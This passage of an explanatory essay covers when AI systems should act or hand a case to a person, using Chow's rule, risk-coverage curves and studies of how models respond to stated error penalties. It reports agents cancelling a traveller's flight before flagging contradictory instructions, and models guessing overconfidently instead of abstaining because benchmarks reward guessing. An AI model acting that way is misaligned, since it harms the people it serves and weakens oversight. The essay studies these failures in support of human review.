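Office drafting is more like that lawyer's desk than the courtroom. In *AI-Generated “Workslop” Is Destroying Productivity*, Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues (2025) gave the name *workslop* to AI-generated work that looks finished but does little to advance the task. They surveyed 1,150 full-time American desk workers in August and September 2025. BetterUp, a coaching company that employs Niederhoffer and sells help with the problem, ran the survey with Stanford University's Social Media Lab.

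*AI-Generated “Workslop” Is Destroying Productivity* reports that about 40 percent of respondents had received workslop in the previous month. Of those who receive it, 34 percent tell teammates or managers. The rest presumably ignore it, send it back or fix it themselves.

The 34 percent is a real reporting rate, but it is probably too high for the travel company's adverts. It counts remarks to teammates, which may never reach whoever runs the AI system. It also comes from work bad enough for people to remember, whereas a copywriter can delete a false upgrade in a minute and forget it.

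Colleagues also have a social reason not to report a bad draft, since doing so may damage a coworker's reputation. About half of those surveyed thought less of the sender's creativity, ability and reliability after receiving workslop, and 42 percent found the sender less trustworthy.

Collins (2025), in *Is there an AI workslop problem?*, criticized the survey for measuring harm without a comparison. People sent each other poor work before AI existed, and those who now send bad AI drafts might have written bad drafts anyway. The survey's questions covered poor AI work but not good AI work or the time it saved. Collins concluded that the survey did not measure lost productivity at all.

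One of the researchers told AB magazine that employees spend nearly two hours on each instance, about 20 minutes more than if the sender had not used AI. On that estimate, AI accounts for only about a sixth of the time, so the published cost of $186 per employee per month should be about $31. The 20-minute figure also depends on respondents' guesses about how long they would have spent otherwise.

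Collins's criticism matters less for detection, since the share of recipients who speak up does not depend on whether AI saves time overall. A bigger weakness here is that the survey covered only work that respondents believed was AI-generated and had recognized as poor, so it could not count a plausible false figure that everyone accepted.

In a follow-up, *Why People Create AI “Workslop”—and How to Stop It*, Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock (2026) found that 53 percent of the same sample admitted sending such work at least some of the time. They attribute this mainly to overwork and vague orders to use AI. Trust within a team was associated with 61 percent less workslop. Edmondson's results suggest that people who trust their team admit more, which should have made workslop look more common in trusting teams, so the link with trust may be real. If it is, distrustful teams may produce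 more bad drafts and report fewer of them.

More recently, in *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,534 Microsoft employees, most of whom answered a question about good and bad practice when a colleague shares AI-assisted work. Of those, 63.6 percent said the sender should at least read and verify the work before sharing it, and 18.9 percent said AI use shifted work onto the recipient. These answers describe what employees of one technology company expect of each other, which may not match what they do. Such expectations can even reduce checking if recipients assume the sender has already done it.

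### Most recorded agent actions are easy to undo

A company might hope to learn about its refund system from other users' experience with AI agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives an idea of what that experience consists of. Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running code or sending a message) from customers who build on its models, then had its own model, Claude, classify them.

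About 80 percent of the calls came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, such as restricted permissions. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 percent of the calls, and only 0.8 percent of the actions appeared to be irreversible. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where programmers can test code by running it and often undo a change that fails. Customer service, sales, finance and online retail each made up at most a few percent.

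In this record, a person or a test was therefore relatively likely to catch an agent's error, and the error was relatively unlikely to do permanent harm. A system that pays refunds without review has neither advantage.

The share with a person involved is probably too high. When Anthropic's researchers checked the classifications by hand, they found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so they treat the figures as upper bounds. The figures may also miss some human involvement, because a customer's staff may review outputs in ways Anthropic cannot see. Some of the recorded actions were probably tests rather than real work. Anthropic sampled calls instead of deployments, which gives extra weight to coding agents that make many small edits. The data cover one supplier in late 2025 and early 2026.

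Human involvement also doesn't guarantee that someone checks the AI's work. On the simplest tasks, 87 percent of calls had some human involvement, against 67 percent on the most complex. New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let it work without approving each action in about 20 percent of sessions, and that share rose to more than 40 percent after 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as supervising differently rather than less. That approach may work well for a programmer who watches the agent edit code, but it would work badly for refunds if the money leaves before anyone can interrupt.

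Even 0.8 percent of the sample is almost 8,000 irreversible actions, and an average over all actions is a poor guide to their error rate. If the travel company's agent takes 10,000 actions in a trial with the same mix, about 80 will be irreversible. If staff check all 80 and find no errors, the true error rate on such actions could still be nearly 4 percent.

### Incident counts do not rank deployments

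A deployment with more reported incidents may not have a higher error rate, because deployments can easily differ more in how errors are checked and reported than in how often they occur. In the first table, the same error rate produced from 8 to 72 reports, depending on the task. If a better model cut the error rate on bookings to 1 percent, the company would still see about 14 reported failures, more than for any of the other three tasks at 5 percent.

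A trend in reported errors within a single deployment can be informative if people check and report as diligently at the end of the period as at the beginning, but they may not. If copywriters who reported 10 percent of the errors they found get used to the model and report only 5 percent, the number of reports halves even though the model hasn't changed. A new reporting button could increase the number of reports, again without any change in the model.

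Reports are still useful for other purposes. Each confirmed report proves that a kind of error can happen, and an employee can trace its cause and search for similar cases. The number of confirmed reports also sets a minimum for the number of errors.

The company can estimate the error rate itself by having an expert check a random sample of cases. For refunds, a sample of 200 would cost $800 at the illustrative price of $4 per case. If the expert finds ten errors, the true rate is probably between 2.4 and 9 percent. That range is wide, but an estimate based on the thirteen reports in the table would have been only 0.65 percent. The sample also includes overpayments in their true proportion, because the expert checks every sampled case whether or not a customer complained.

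The company can measure detection too, by planting errors. It could put 50 false claims into advert drafts and count how many the copywriters report, while someone keeps a list of the claims and makes sure none is published. If the copywriters report five, about one such error in ten reaches the people responsible for the system. The planted claims have to resemble the model's own mistakes, because copywriters will notice absurd claims more readily than plausible ones.

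A lawyer can check the legal terms in all twenty of a year's contracts for $2,000, so the company does not need to sample them. The lawyer can find a bad clause years before a hotel uses it.

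## Set the confidence level at which the system hands over

An audit of 200 refunds lets the travel company estimate how often its system is wrong overall. To decide which of tomorrow's refunds an employee should handle, the company can use a rule Chow published in 1970. The rule needs the error cost *w*, the review cost *c* and the probability *p* that the system is right about a particular case.

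### Chow's rule

If the system acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, and a wrong action costs *w*. Acting therefore costs (1 − *p*) × *w* on average. Escalating costs *c*, assuming for now that the employee always decides correctly. The system should act if

(1 − *p*) × *w* < *c*

Dividing both sides by *w* gives 1 − *p* < *c*/*w*, which is the same as

*p* > 1 − *c*/*w*

The right-hand side is the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2021) sets the error cost to 1, so its threshold is one minus the review cost. The two versions agree because only the ratio of the costs matters. If wages and compensation both double, the threshold stays the same.

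At the company's illustrative prices, the threshold is 0.20 for advert drafts, 0.90 for refunds, 0.96 for bookings and 0.995 for legal terms.

The threshold for drafts is so low that a draft with only a 30 percent chance of being right would go through without review. Skipping the review makes sense because it would cost $4, while the average loss from such a draft is $3.50. If the company published adverts directly and a false promise cost it $500, the threshold would rise to 0.992.

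*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a different rule, under which an agent escalates if its probability of success is below a threshold, if the action is irreversible, or if the action exceeds a spending limit. This rule is simpler to set up, but it can waste reviews. For example, the agent would escalate a nonrefundable $3 seat reservation even though the review costs more than the seat. Chow's rule needs no separate condition for irreversible actions, because errors that are hard to undo already have a higher cost. But when nobody can put a limit on the possible loss, it is still safer to prohibit the action outright.

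### Separate the strong cases from the weak ones

Suppose the system's 95 percent accuracy is an average over two groups of bookings. It is 99 percent likely to be right on 80 percent of bookings and 79 percent likely to be right on the other 20 percent. The first group might include a return flight with both dates typed in full, and the second a request for "the weekend after Easter".

Acting on a weak booking costs $21 on average, while escalating it costs $4. Acting on a strong one costs $1. If the system acts on the strong bookings and escalates the weak ones, errors and reviews each cost an average of 80 cents per booking, for a total of $1.60. The table compares this policy with treating every case alike, again at illustrative prices.

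| Task | Threshold | Act on every case | Escalate every case | Follow Chow's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting an advert | 0.20 | $0.25 | $4 | $0.25 (act on all) |
| Issuing a refund | 0.90 | $2 | $4 | $1.12 (escalate the weak 20%) |
| Making a booking | 0.96 | $5 | $4 | $1.60 (escalate the weak 20%) |
| Agreeing a legal term | 0.995 | $1,000 | $100 | $100 (escalate all) |

Only the low-confidence refunds are worth reviewing. For legal terms, even the high-confidence cases fall below the threshold, because errors in a clause that is 99 percent likely to be right still cost $200 on average, twice the lawyer's fee.

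The saving depends on how well the system's confidence scores separate correct bookings from wrong ones. If the system gave every booking a confidence of 95 percent, the company could do no better than escalate them all at $4 each.

Sometimes the system can ask the customer instead of an employee. *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* (Latif, Sandu and colleagues, 2026) adapts Chow's rule to voice assistants that can ask a question before acting. The adapted rule also includes the benefit of a correct action, so the confidence threshold is 1 − cost of asking / (benefit + error cost). If the benefit is 1 and asking costs 0.3, the assistant should be at least 85 percent sure before a reversible action whose error costs 1, and at least 97 percent sure before an irreversible action whose error costs 10.

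Suppose a confirmation screen costs the travel company 50 cents per booking in lost sales. If customers caught every error on it, showing it to everyone would be cheaper than sending the weak bookings to employees. But if customers missed half of the errors, the screen would cost $3 per booking, including $2.50 for the missed errors, and sending the weak bookings to employees would be cheaper.

### Reviewers make mistakes and run out of time

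Employees also get cases wrong. If their error rate is *r*, escalating costs *c* + *r* × *w*, and the threshold falls to 1 − *c*/*w* − *r*. If employees get 2 percent of bookings wrong, the threshold for bookings falls from 0.96 to 0.94. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives the same threshold for an AI agent that can hand its work to a stronger model.

The lawyer's own errors can reverse the decision on legal terms. If the lawyer gets 1 percent of clauses wrong, the threshold is 0.985, and the system should accept the strong clauses itself. Accepting one costs $200 on average, while escalating it costs $300, made up of the lawyer's $100 fee and $200 in expected errors.

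However, the formula assumes that the lawyer starts afresh and is equally likely to err on easy and hard clauses. If the lawyer instead checks the model's answer and catches 80 percent of its errors, review reduces the $200 loss to $40. Adding the $100 cost of the review brings the total to $140, so review is worthwhile. The company therefore needs to know how its reviewers work as well as how often they are wrong. It should also measure their error rate on the cases that the system escalates, which are likely to be harder than average.

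Reviewers may not have time for every case below the threshold. Suppose 100 weak bookings and 100 weak refunds arrive in a day, and reviewers can handle only 100 cases. Escalating a weak booking saves $17 and a weak refund $4.40, so reviewers should take the bookings. The company would get the same result by setting the thresholds as if a review cost $10. The threshold would then be 0.90 for bookings and 0.75 for refunds, so the weak refunds, at 0.79, would go through without review.

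*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves that the best strategy is to escalate the cases whose expected loss is above a cutoff. This holds whether the designer sets a price for each review, a maximum error rate, or a minimum share of cases that the system must handle. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) reaches the same conclusion for decisions with two possible answers and a cap on how often the system may abstain. If many cases are exactly at the cutoff, the system may have to choose among them at random. For example, if employees have time to review only 60 of 100 bookings with the same expected loss, they can take any 60.

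The review cost can also vary from case to case, as *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) allows. A refund request in a language that only one employee reads is expensive to review, so the system should handle it without review at a lower confidence than it would need for other requests. The paper also covers outputs that are amounts. If the cost of an error grows with its square, the expected cost is proportional to the variance of the right amount, given what the system knows. The system should escalate when that expected cost exceeds the review cost. Suppose an offer of compensation that is off by $20 costs the company $4, and one that is off by $40 costs $16. If a review costs $4, the system should escalate when the standard deviation is above $20.

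### Different errors need different thresholds

The system can make better refund decisions if it uses separate costs for wrong payments ($30) and wrong refusals ($70) instead of their $40 average. Escalating a case to an employee costs $4, so the system should pay only if it is more than 87 percent sure that the customer is entitled to the refund (1 − 4/30), and refuse only if it is more than 94 percent sure that the customer is not (1 − 4/70). It should escalate everything in between. With the single threshold of 90 percent based on the average, the system would refuse a customer when it was 92 percent sure, at an average loss of $5.60 instead of the $4 for escalating.

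A system may have to weigh more than two possible mistakes. In *CATWAY*, Derner (2026) assigned losses to the choices of a household robot that can carry out an instruction, ask about it or refuse. The loss is 20 for carrying out an unsafe instruction, 2 for asking about an unsafe one and 1 for asking about a clear one. If an instruction is either clear or unsafe, the robot should carry it out only when the chance that it is clear exceeds 18/19, or about 95 percent. If it is either clear or impossible, the threshold falls to two-thirds, because the loss for attempting an impossible instruction is only 3. In text-based tests with three small models, Derner's system carried out none of 142 unsafe instructions. Its average loss on household instructions was 0.28, against 0.57 to 0.83 for three simpler approaches.

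In *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) suggest that companies that cannot price their errors set a separate cap for each kind of case on the share that the system hands over. In one of their datasets, the rarer kind made up only 8 percent of cases. With a single cap of 30 percent on all cases, an earlier method handed over 73 percent of the rare ones and 27 percent of the common ones. With separate caps, both shares stayed just below 30 percent. If few claimants are entitled to a refund, a single cap could likewise leave most of the entitled ones waiting for an employee.

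### What overconfidence costs

Chow's rule works well only if the probabilities that go into it are accurate. Suppose the system is 97 percent confident in a booking that is really 93 percent likely to be right. Its confidence is above the 96 percent threshold, so it acts and loses $7 on average, although escalating would have cost $4. Underconfidence wastes money too. If the system is 95 percent confident in a booking that is 99 percent likely to be right, it spends $4 on a review to avoid an average loss of $1.

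A wrong probability does no harm if it leads to the same decision as the true one. Charoenphakdee and colleagues' method therefore learns whether the probability is above the threshold without estimating its exact value. Shaikh proves that, at the threshold where acting and escalating cost the same, the average extra cost of using estimated probabilities is at most the cost of an error times the average gap between the estimated and true probabilities. An average gap of four percentage points can therefore cost up to $4 per booking, but up to $800 per legal term.

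The worst cases are when the system is confidently wrong. In a simulation, Shaikh made some of an agent's failures look exactly like its successes. As the share of such failures rose from zero to 30 percent, the accuracy of the final answers fell from 95.2 to 85.7 percent, and the escalation rate fell from 47 to 37 percent. A manager who saw only the escalation rate might think the agent was improving.

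*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes. The travel company could similarly set a higher threshold for a new type of fare if audits show the system is overconfident about it.

Confidence scores can also be too coarse. One way to get a score is to have a model answer the same question ten times and count how many answers agree. The answers are often unanimous, so many cases get the same score. If unanimous bookings are right 95 percent of the time, all of them fall below the 0.96 threshold and the system never books anything. Derner found this problem in two of six model configurations, where a system that relied only on this count never carried out a clear instruction. Adding graded ratings of ambiguity,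 feasibility and risk solved the problem.

The probability has to be for the whole action. Latif and colleagues point out that a voice command is safe to follow only if the speaker was addressing the assistant, had the authority to give the command, and said what the assistant heard. If each is 95 percent likely and they are independent, the chance that all three hold is only 86 percent. Likewise, a booking is correct only if the traveler, date and airport are all right.

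A very high threshold is hard to verify. At twenty contracts a year, the company would need about thirty years without an error to show with 95 percent confidence that the system gets fewer than 0.5 percent of legal terms wrong.

### The risk-coverage curve

A company can also choose a threshold by measuring coverage and selective risk at each possible setting. *Coverage* is the share of cases that the system handles without escalating, and *selective risk* is the error rate among those cases. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) studies the trade-off between the two, which people usually draw as a *risk-coverage curve*.

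In the 80/20 example, the system has a selective risk of 5 percent at full coverage. If it escalates half of the weak cases, coverage falls to 90 percent and selective risk to 3.2 percent. If it escalates all the weak cases, coverage falls to 80 percent and selective risk to 1 percent. Escalating strong cases too would not reduce selective risk further, because they are all equally likely to be right.

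To draw the curve, the company ranks a sample of cases by confidence and has an expert check them. The curve depends only on the ranking, as Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) note in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*. A system that overstates its confidence by the same amount on every case therefore has the same curve as a calibrated one. The company can then find the stated confidence at which bookings are 96 percent likely to be right and use that as the threshold.

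Geifman and El-Yaniv tested this approach on image recognition. One of their networks, which sorted small photographs into ten categories, got about 6.5 percent wrong when it answered every case. They then chose confidence thresholds to keep the error rate below a target with high probability, a kind of guarantee that a later section covers. With a target of 2 percent, the network answered 85 percent of the test cases and got 1.5 percent of those wrong. With a target of 1 percent, it answered 79 percent and got 0.9 percent wrong. On a harder set of images, they compared two ways of computing confidence for the same network. When the network answered 60 percent of cases, one method gave an error rate of 10 percent and the other more than 20 percent, so a better confidence score can halve the errors without any change to the model.

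Chow's rule applies the threshold to each case, so the strong bookings cannot make up for the weak ones. A manager might instead treat the 0.96 threshold for bookings as a target for the average and accept a selective risk of 4 percent. In the 80/20 example, the system could meet that target at 94 percent coverage by acting on most of the weak bookings. The average cost would then be $4 per booking, the same as escalating everything, so the company would gain nothing from telling cases apart.

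A target of zero errors can be even worse, because the system may have to decline every case to guarantee it. El-Yaniv and Wiener proved this for some classifiers and some data.

### Check just before the irreversible step

Many tasks have several steps. An agent booking a flight might read the request, search for flights, compare fares and then pay. Having an employee approve all four steps would cost $16, most of it spent on steps the agent can repeat for almost nothing. A single check just before payment costs $4, and by then the agent has gathered most of the evidence the employee would need.

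*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes approval before an action and review afterwards as two common designs. Review afterwards works for a draft, but it works for a booking only if somebody checks the booking before the free cancellation period ends.

An irreversible step can come before the end of a task. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. Each pair had one task that the agent should complete and a nearly identical one that gave it a reason to stop. In one task, the user asked to cancel a flight and book another, but the instructions for the new flight contradicted each other. Seven models canceled the flight before pointing this out, which would have left a real traveler without a ticket. The check should therefore come before the cancellation and cover both bookings.

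In this case, it would not have helped to wait for an employee to notice the problem or to stop the agent as soon as it became unsure. Shaikh uses a model to explain why it can be worth letting an agent continue. At each step, the agent estimates its chance of eventually succeeding and escalates if that chance is below a threshold. Continuing uses a little computing time but gives the agent more evidence. In Shaikh's simulation of a 40-step task, the best threshold was between 0.02 and 0.08 until the last step, where it jumped to 0.75. This means that before the last step, the agent should escalate only if it is almost certain to fail.

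A simpler rule compared escalating now with finishing the task but left out the value of further evidence. It escalated 62 percent of cases at the first step, reached 93.4 percent accuracy against 96 percent for the best policy, and cost more. These figures come from a simulation in which the stronger model was equally reliable on easy and hard cases. Shaikh has not tested the full policy on real coding models, but a test of a version with a constant threshold confirmed two of three predictions. Shaikh's model also treats errors as harmless until the final answer. If an agent has to cancel a ticket halfway through, the high threshold should apply at that step.

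*Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026) examined workflows from n8n, a platform for connecting software services, and found that only 2.78 percent put a person between the model's output and an outside action. In 68.32 percent, the output led to an action directly or through automated logic. That logic may include good checks, and some of the actions may be harmless, so the figures do not show how many workflows need a person.

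Latif and colleagues held back each action by an assistant until a separate program had assessed the evidence for it. In tests on recorded speech, the share of other people's conversation that the assistant acted on fell from 41 percent to between 7 and 10 percent. It still served 83 to 85 percent of valid requests, provided that its clarifying questions succeeded.

*Think Before You Act* (2026) tests a similar check on customer service agents. Before an agent books, cancels or changes anything, code compares the action with the records, and a second model answers questions about the conversation, such as whether the customer asked for it. If the check finds a problem, the agent gets feedback and can try again. On 50 airline tasks, the share solved in all three attempts rose for four of six models and fell for two. All eight models improved on telecom tasks, but this is weak evidence that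 checking irreversible actions helps, because the main failure there was giving up too early and the system had an extra check for that.

Two of the system's settings would be too permissive for the travel company. The second model's answer counts against an action only if it gives the action at most a 5 percent chance of meeting a requirement, whereas a booking should go to an employee if its chance of being right is below 96 percent. Also, after the check has rejected two attempts, the agent's next attempt takes effect unchecked. The travel company's system should hand the booking to an employee after the second rejection.

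## Test whether the model responds to the stated penalty

The simplest way to apply a threshold would be to write the costs into the model's instructions and let the model decide. The travel company could tell its system that a wrong booking costs $100 and an employee's check costs $4 (both illustrative), so that it hands over every booking that is less than 96 percent likely to be right. This works only if the model becomes more cautious when told that errors are expensive.

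### Why models learn to guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that a model will respond to a stated penalty. Most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10 percent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average if it guesses and zero if it abstains, so it scores best by always guessing. Of ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper, nine graded this way and the tenth gave partial credit for abstaining. Developers choose and tune models by such scores, which rewards guessing throughout development.

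*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) shows this effect on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of the questions and got more than three-quarters wrong. It was still slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

Their proposal is to state the penalty in the question. In the 2025 wording, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is the confidence above which the model should answer. If *p* is the chance of being right, answering earns

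*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

on average, which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. A threshold of 75 percent therefore needs a penalty of 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2, which would make answering worthwhile from 67 percent.) The company's 96 percent threshold for bookings corresponds to a penalty of 24.

This argument explains why a model might guess when nobody mentions a penalty. How it behaves after reading one is a question for experiments.

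### Every model starts with its own threshold

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, first measured when models escalate if the prompt doesn't mention costs. They tested eight models from four families on records of human decisions. The models predicted whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. A fifth set of cases, about whom a self-driving car should save, was a side check.

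Each model made a prediction and then chose whether to act on it or escalate the case to a person. The prompt contained a hint about how predictable the case was, for example that lenders had approved 91 percent of applicants with a credit score above 700. By varying the hint, the researchers estimated the accuracy at which a model escalated half of its cases, and they treated this as the model's implied threshold.

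The thresholds ranged from about 53 percent for GPT-5-mini to above 100 percent for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A threshold above 100 percent comes from extending a fitted line, and means that the model tends to escalate more than half of its cases even when the hint makes the prediction nearly certain. Neither model size nor family predicted the threshold. GPT-5-nano, a smaller relative of GPT-5-mini, had a threshold of 91 percent. The threshold was 56 percent for Qwen3.5-9B and 81 percent for a much larger Qwen3.5 model.

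By Chow's rule, a threshold of 53 percent suits a task in which an error costs about twice as much as a review, and 91 percent suits a task in which an error costs eleven times as much. At the company's illustrative prices, a wrong refund costs ten times as much as a review, so GPT-5-nano would happen to be about right for refunds. It would be much too cautious for advert drafts and not nearly cautious enough for legal terms.

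The researchers also removed the hint to infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy. If a model escalated as often without a hint as with a hint of 90 percent, they took its estimate to be 90 percent. By this measure, models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case, or 66 percent. The measure is indirect, and some models' escalation rates did not fall steadily as the hinted accuracy rose, so individual results may be off.

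An average can hide large errors in both directions. On average, GPT-5-mini estimated its accuracy at 80 percent, close to the actual 78 percent. But it underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 points on loans and overestimated it by as much as 27 points on toxic comments. The travel company should therefore check a model's confidence separately for each task.

### What a stated cost changed

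DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told two of the models that the penalty for a wrong answer was four times the penalty for escalating, which makes 75 percent the best confidence threshold for answering. They counted how often each model chose the option with the lower expected penalty.

| What the model received | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| The hint only | 64.7% | 62.0% |
| The hint and the 4:1 cost | 75.8% | 63.9% |
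| The hint and more reasoning | 73.2% | 61.9% |
| The hint, the cost and more reasoning | 87.1% | 78.8% |

The combination helped both models most. Stating the cost alone had almost no effect on Qwen3.5-9B but improved GPT-5-mini by 11 points, although DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju write in their introduction that it has no effect. OpenAI doesn't let users switch off GPT-5-mini's reasoning completely, so the little that remained may have helped.

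These results are weaker evidence of sensitivity to the penalty than they look. The prompts used only one ratio. Both models began with thresholds well below 75 percent, so anything that made them more cautious, even a general warning with no number, would have improved their scores. Showing that the size of the penalty matters would require trying several ratios in an otherwise identical prompt.

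The fine-tuning of Qwen3.5-9B (further training on examples) did use several cost ratios, from 2:1 to 50:1. Each example showed the same steps: reading the accuracy from the hint, subtracting it from 100 percent to get the error rate, multiplying that by the cost ratio, and escalating if the result was above 1. The trained model made the best choice almost every time, even on the film data, which was not in the training examples.

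Without the hint, the model's score fell to about 84 percent. It still followed the steps and did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy, usually between 75 and 85 percent. At 50:1 the threshold is 98 percent, so any guess in that range leads the model to escalate, which is usually right. At 2:1 the threshold is 50 percent, so the same guesses lead it to act. At 4:1 the threshold is 75 percent, close enough to the guesses that the exact number matters, and the model chose correctly in only 48 to 68 percent of cases.

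Fine-tuning had therefore taught the model to use a probability but not to estimate one. A booking system trained this way would have the same problem. If it guessed 80 percent for every booking, it would escalate them all.

### Penalties for the model's own answers

In a real deployment, the model isn't told how likely an answer is to be right, so it has to estimate this itself. Several studies have tested this, mostly with exam questions.

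Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 frontier models that a wrong answer would lose them 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. The questions came from school mathematics, medical exams and graduate-level science. The models typically abstained less than 1 percent of the time and got more than 10 percent wrong, and raising the penalty changed little. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 100, a model that answers everything and is right 90 percent of the time loses 9.1 points per question on average. It would score zero by abstaining every time.

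In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also asked models to state their confidence. As the penalty rose from 0.1 to 100, both the confidence and the abstention rate stayed almost flat. The abstention rate should have risen with the penalty, while confidence should stay flat because the penalty doesn't change how likely an answer is to be right. Telling the models to use their stated confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

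A model might ignore a penalty because it doesn't weigh costs, or because it doesn't treat abstaining as an option. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) separated these two explanations. Its main tests covered 12 versions of four small open models, with stated thresholds based on wording by Kalai and colleagues. At a threshold of 75 percent, the models abstained on 20 percent of questions on average, and on 91 percent when an extra line told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain".

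The threshold in the rule had almost no effect. With the extra line, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 percent lowered abstention by 0.8 points. Without the line, abstention fell by 5.5 points, although it should have risen. This model already abstained on more than 90 percent of questions, so it had little room to abstain more. But in four other models that abstained on only 38 to 66 percent, the rate changed by 3.4 points at most.

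Moon also looked for individual decisions that contradicted each other. A model that declines a question when the threshold is 50 percent should not answer the same question when it is 90 percent. Without the extra line, models made contradictory decisions on an average of 13.5 percent of questions, and the worst model did so on 40 percent.

Wording mattered more than the threshold. Three rewordings of the 75 percent rule gave abstention rates of 10, 24 and 35 percent, while a sentence that allowed the model to say "I don't know", with no threshold, gave 55 percent. A manager who adds a penalty to a prompt and sees more escalations may therefore conclude that the model is weighing costs when it is only responding to permission to escalate.

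Larger models may do somewhat better. Kalai and colleagues ran their version of the test on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Moon reports that all four abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but that at thresholds of 75 and 90 percent they all scored worse than a model that always abstains. Moon also cites work by Kumaran and colleagues in which large models adjusted their abstention rate in the right direction but not to the right level. GPT-4o, for example, declined 47 percent of questions when the threshold was only 10 percent.

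### Why gambles give a different result

Frontier models do react to stakes in another kind of experiment. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna et al., 2026) offered models a choice between a guaranteed sum and a 50/50 gamble. The gamble kept the same shape while its average payoff rose in steps from $10 to $10 million.

Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave up about 5 percent of the average payoff for certainty when that average was $10, and about 15 percent when it was $10 million. At the larger amount, they would accept a certain $8.5 million in place of an even chance of $5 million or $15 million. Claude Sonnet 5's discount rose from 10 to 24 percent, and GPT-5.6 Sol's rose from zero to about 8 percent. Two older open models, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-8B, stayed within 4 percent of risk-neutral at every scale.

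The results may differ from those of the exam tests because the odds are stated in a gamble. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) found a large difference between questions and gambles in six models from 2024. A correct answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so refusing was always the best choice, but the models refused only 6 to 42 percent of hard science questions. The same models refused 93 to 99 percent of the time when given a pure gamble with the same payoffs.

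Those models are now mainly of historical interest, but GPT-5-mini shows a similar contrast. When it was given a hint about accuracy, stating the penalty for errors improved its choices by 11 to 14 points. In tests by Wang and colleagues, where it had to judge its own answers to very hard questions, its decisions matched its stated confidence only 26 percent of the time at penalties of 10 or more. The tasks differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

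When Moon told the small models how likely their answer was to be correct, the threshold still barely affected their choices. Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 did respond when given a probability, but when they had to decide whether to give their own answers, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 percent changed their abstention rates by only about 3 points.

The other explanation is that newer models are more sensitive to stakes. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-8B fit this explanation, since they didn't react to the size of the gamble or, in the exam tests, to the penalty. But the gambles don't measure quite what the travel company needs to know. Both payoffs grow together, so their ratio stays the same, and someone who wants the highest average winnings should treat $10 and $10 million alike. Chow's threshold also depends only on the ratio of the costs. By that standard, the older models behaved correctly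 in the gambles and the frontier models were too cautious.

The stated odds probably account for much of the gap, because they made a difference within the same models. Newer models may also respond more, as the results for Gemini 3 Pro and the others suggest. Running both kinds of test on the latest models would show how much each explanation contributes. Until then, a company can't infer from a model's caution with large sums that it will escalate a doubtful booking. It also can't assume that a trial with small sums predicts what the model will do with large ones, as Mikaelson and colleagues point out.

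### Keep the threshold outside the model

If a model doesn't apply a threshold reliably, ordinary software can apply it instead. The model produces an answer and a confidence score, and a line of code compares the score with the threshold for the task. When wages or compensation change, only the threshold has to be updated.

Wang and colleagues tried this with ten models on their hardest questions, using the models' stated confidence. At penalties of 10 or more, every model scored better than when it made its own decisions. On a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty, GPT-5-nano rose from −0.688 to −0.004, and Gemini 3 Flash from −0.517 to −0.169. Because the models were overconfident, all ten still scored below zero, and refusing every question would have been better. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy ranged from 47 to 85 points across the models.

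Graded examples can correct a model's confidence scores. Moon asked each small model whether its own answer was true, then used graded answers to convert the reply into a realistic probability. When the models answered only if that probability met a threshold, they answered 46 percent of questions at a threshold of 50 percent, 17 percent at 75 percent and 4 percent at 90 percent. Under this method, raising the threshold can never increase the share of questions answered, a behavior the prompts had failed to produce.

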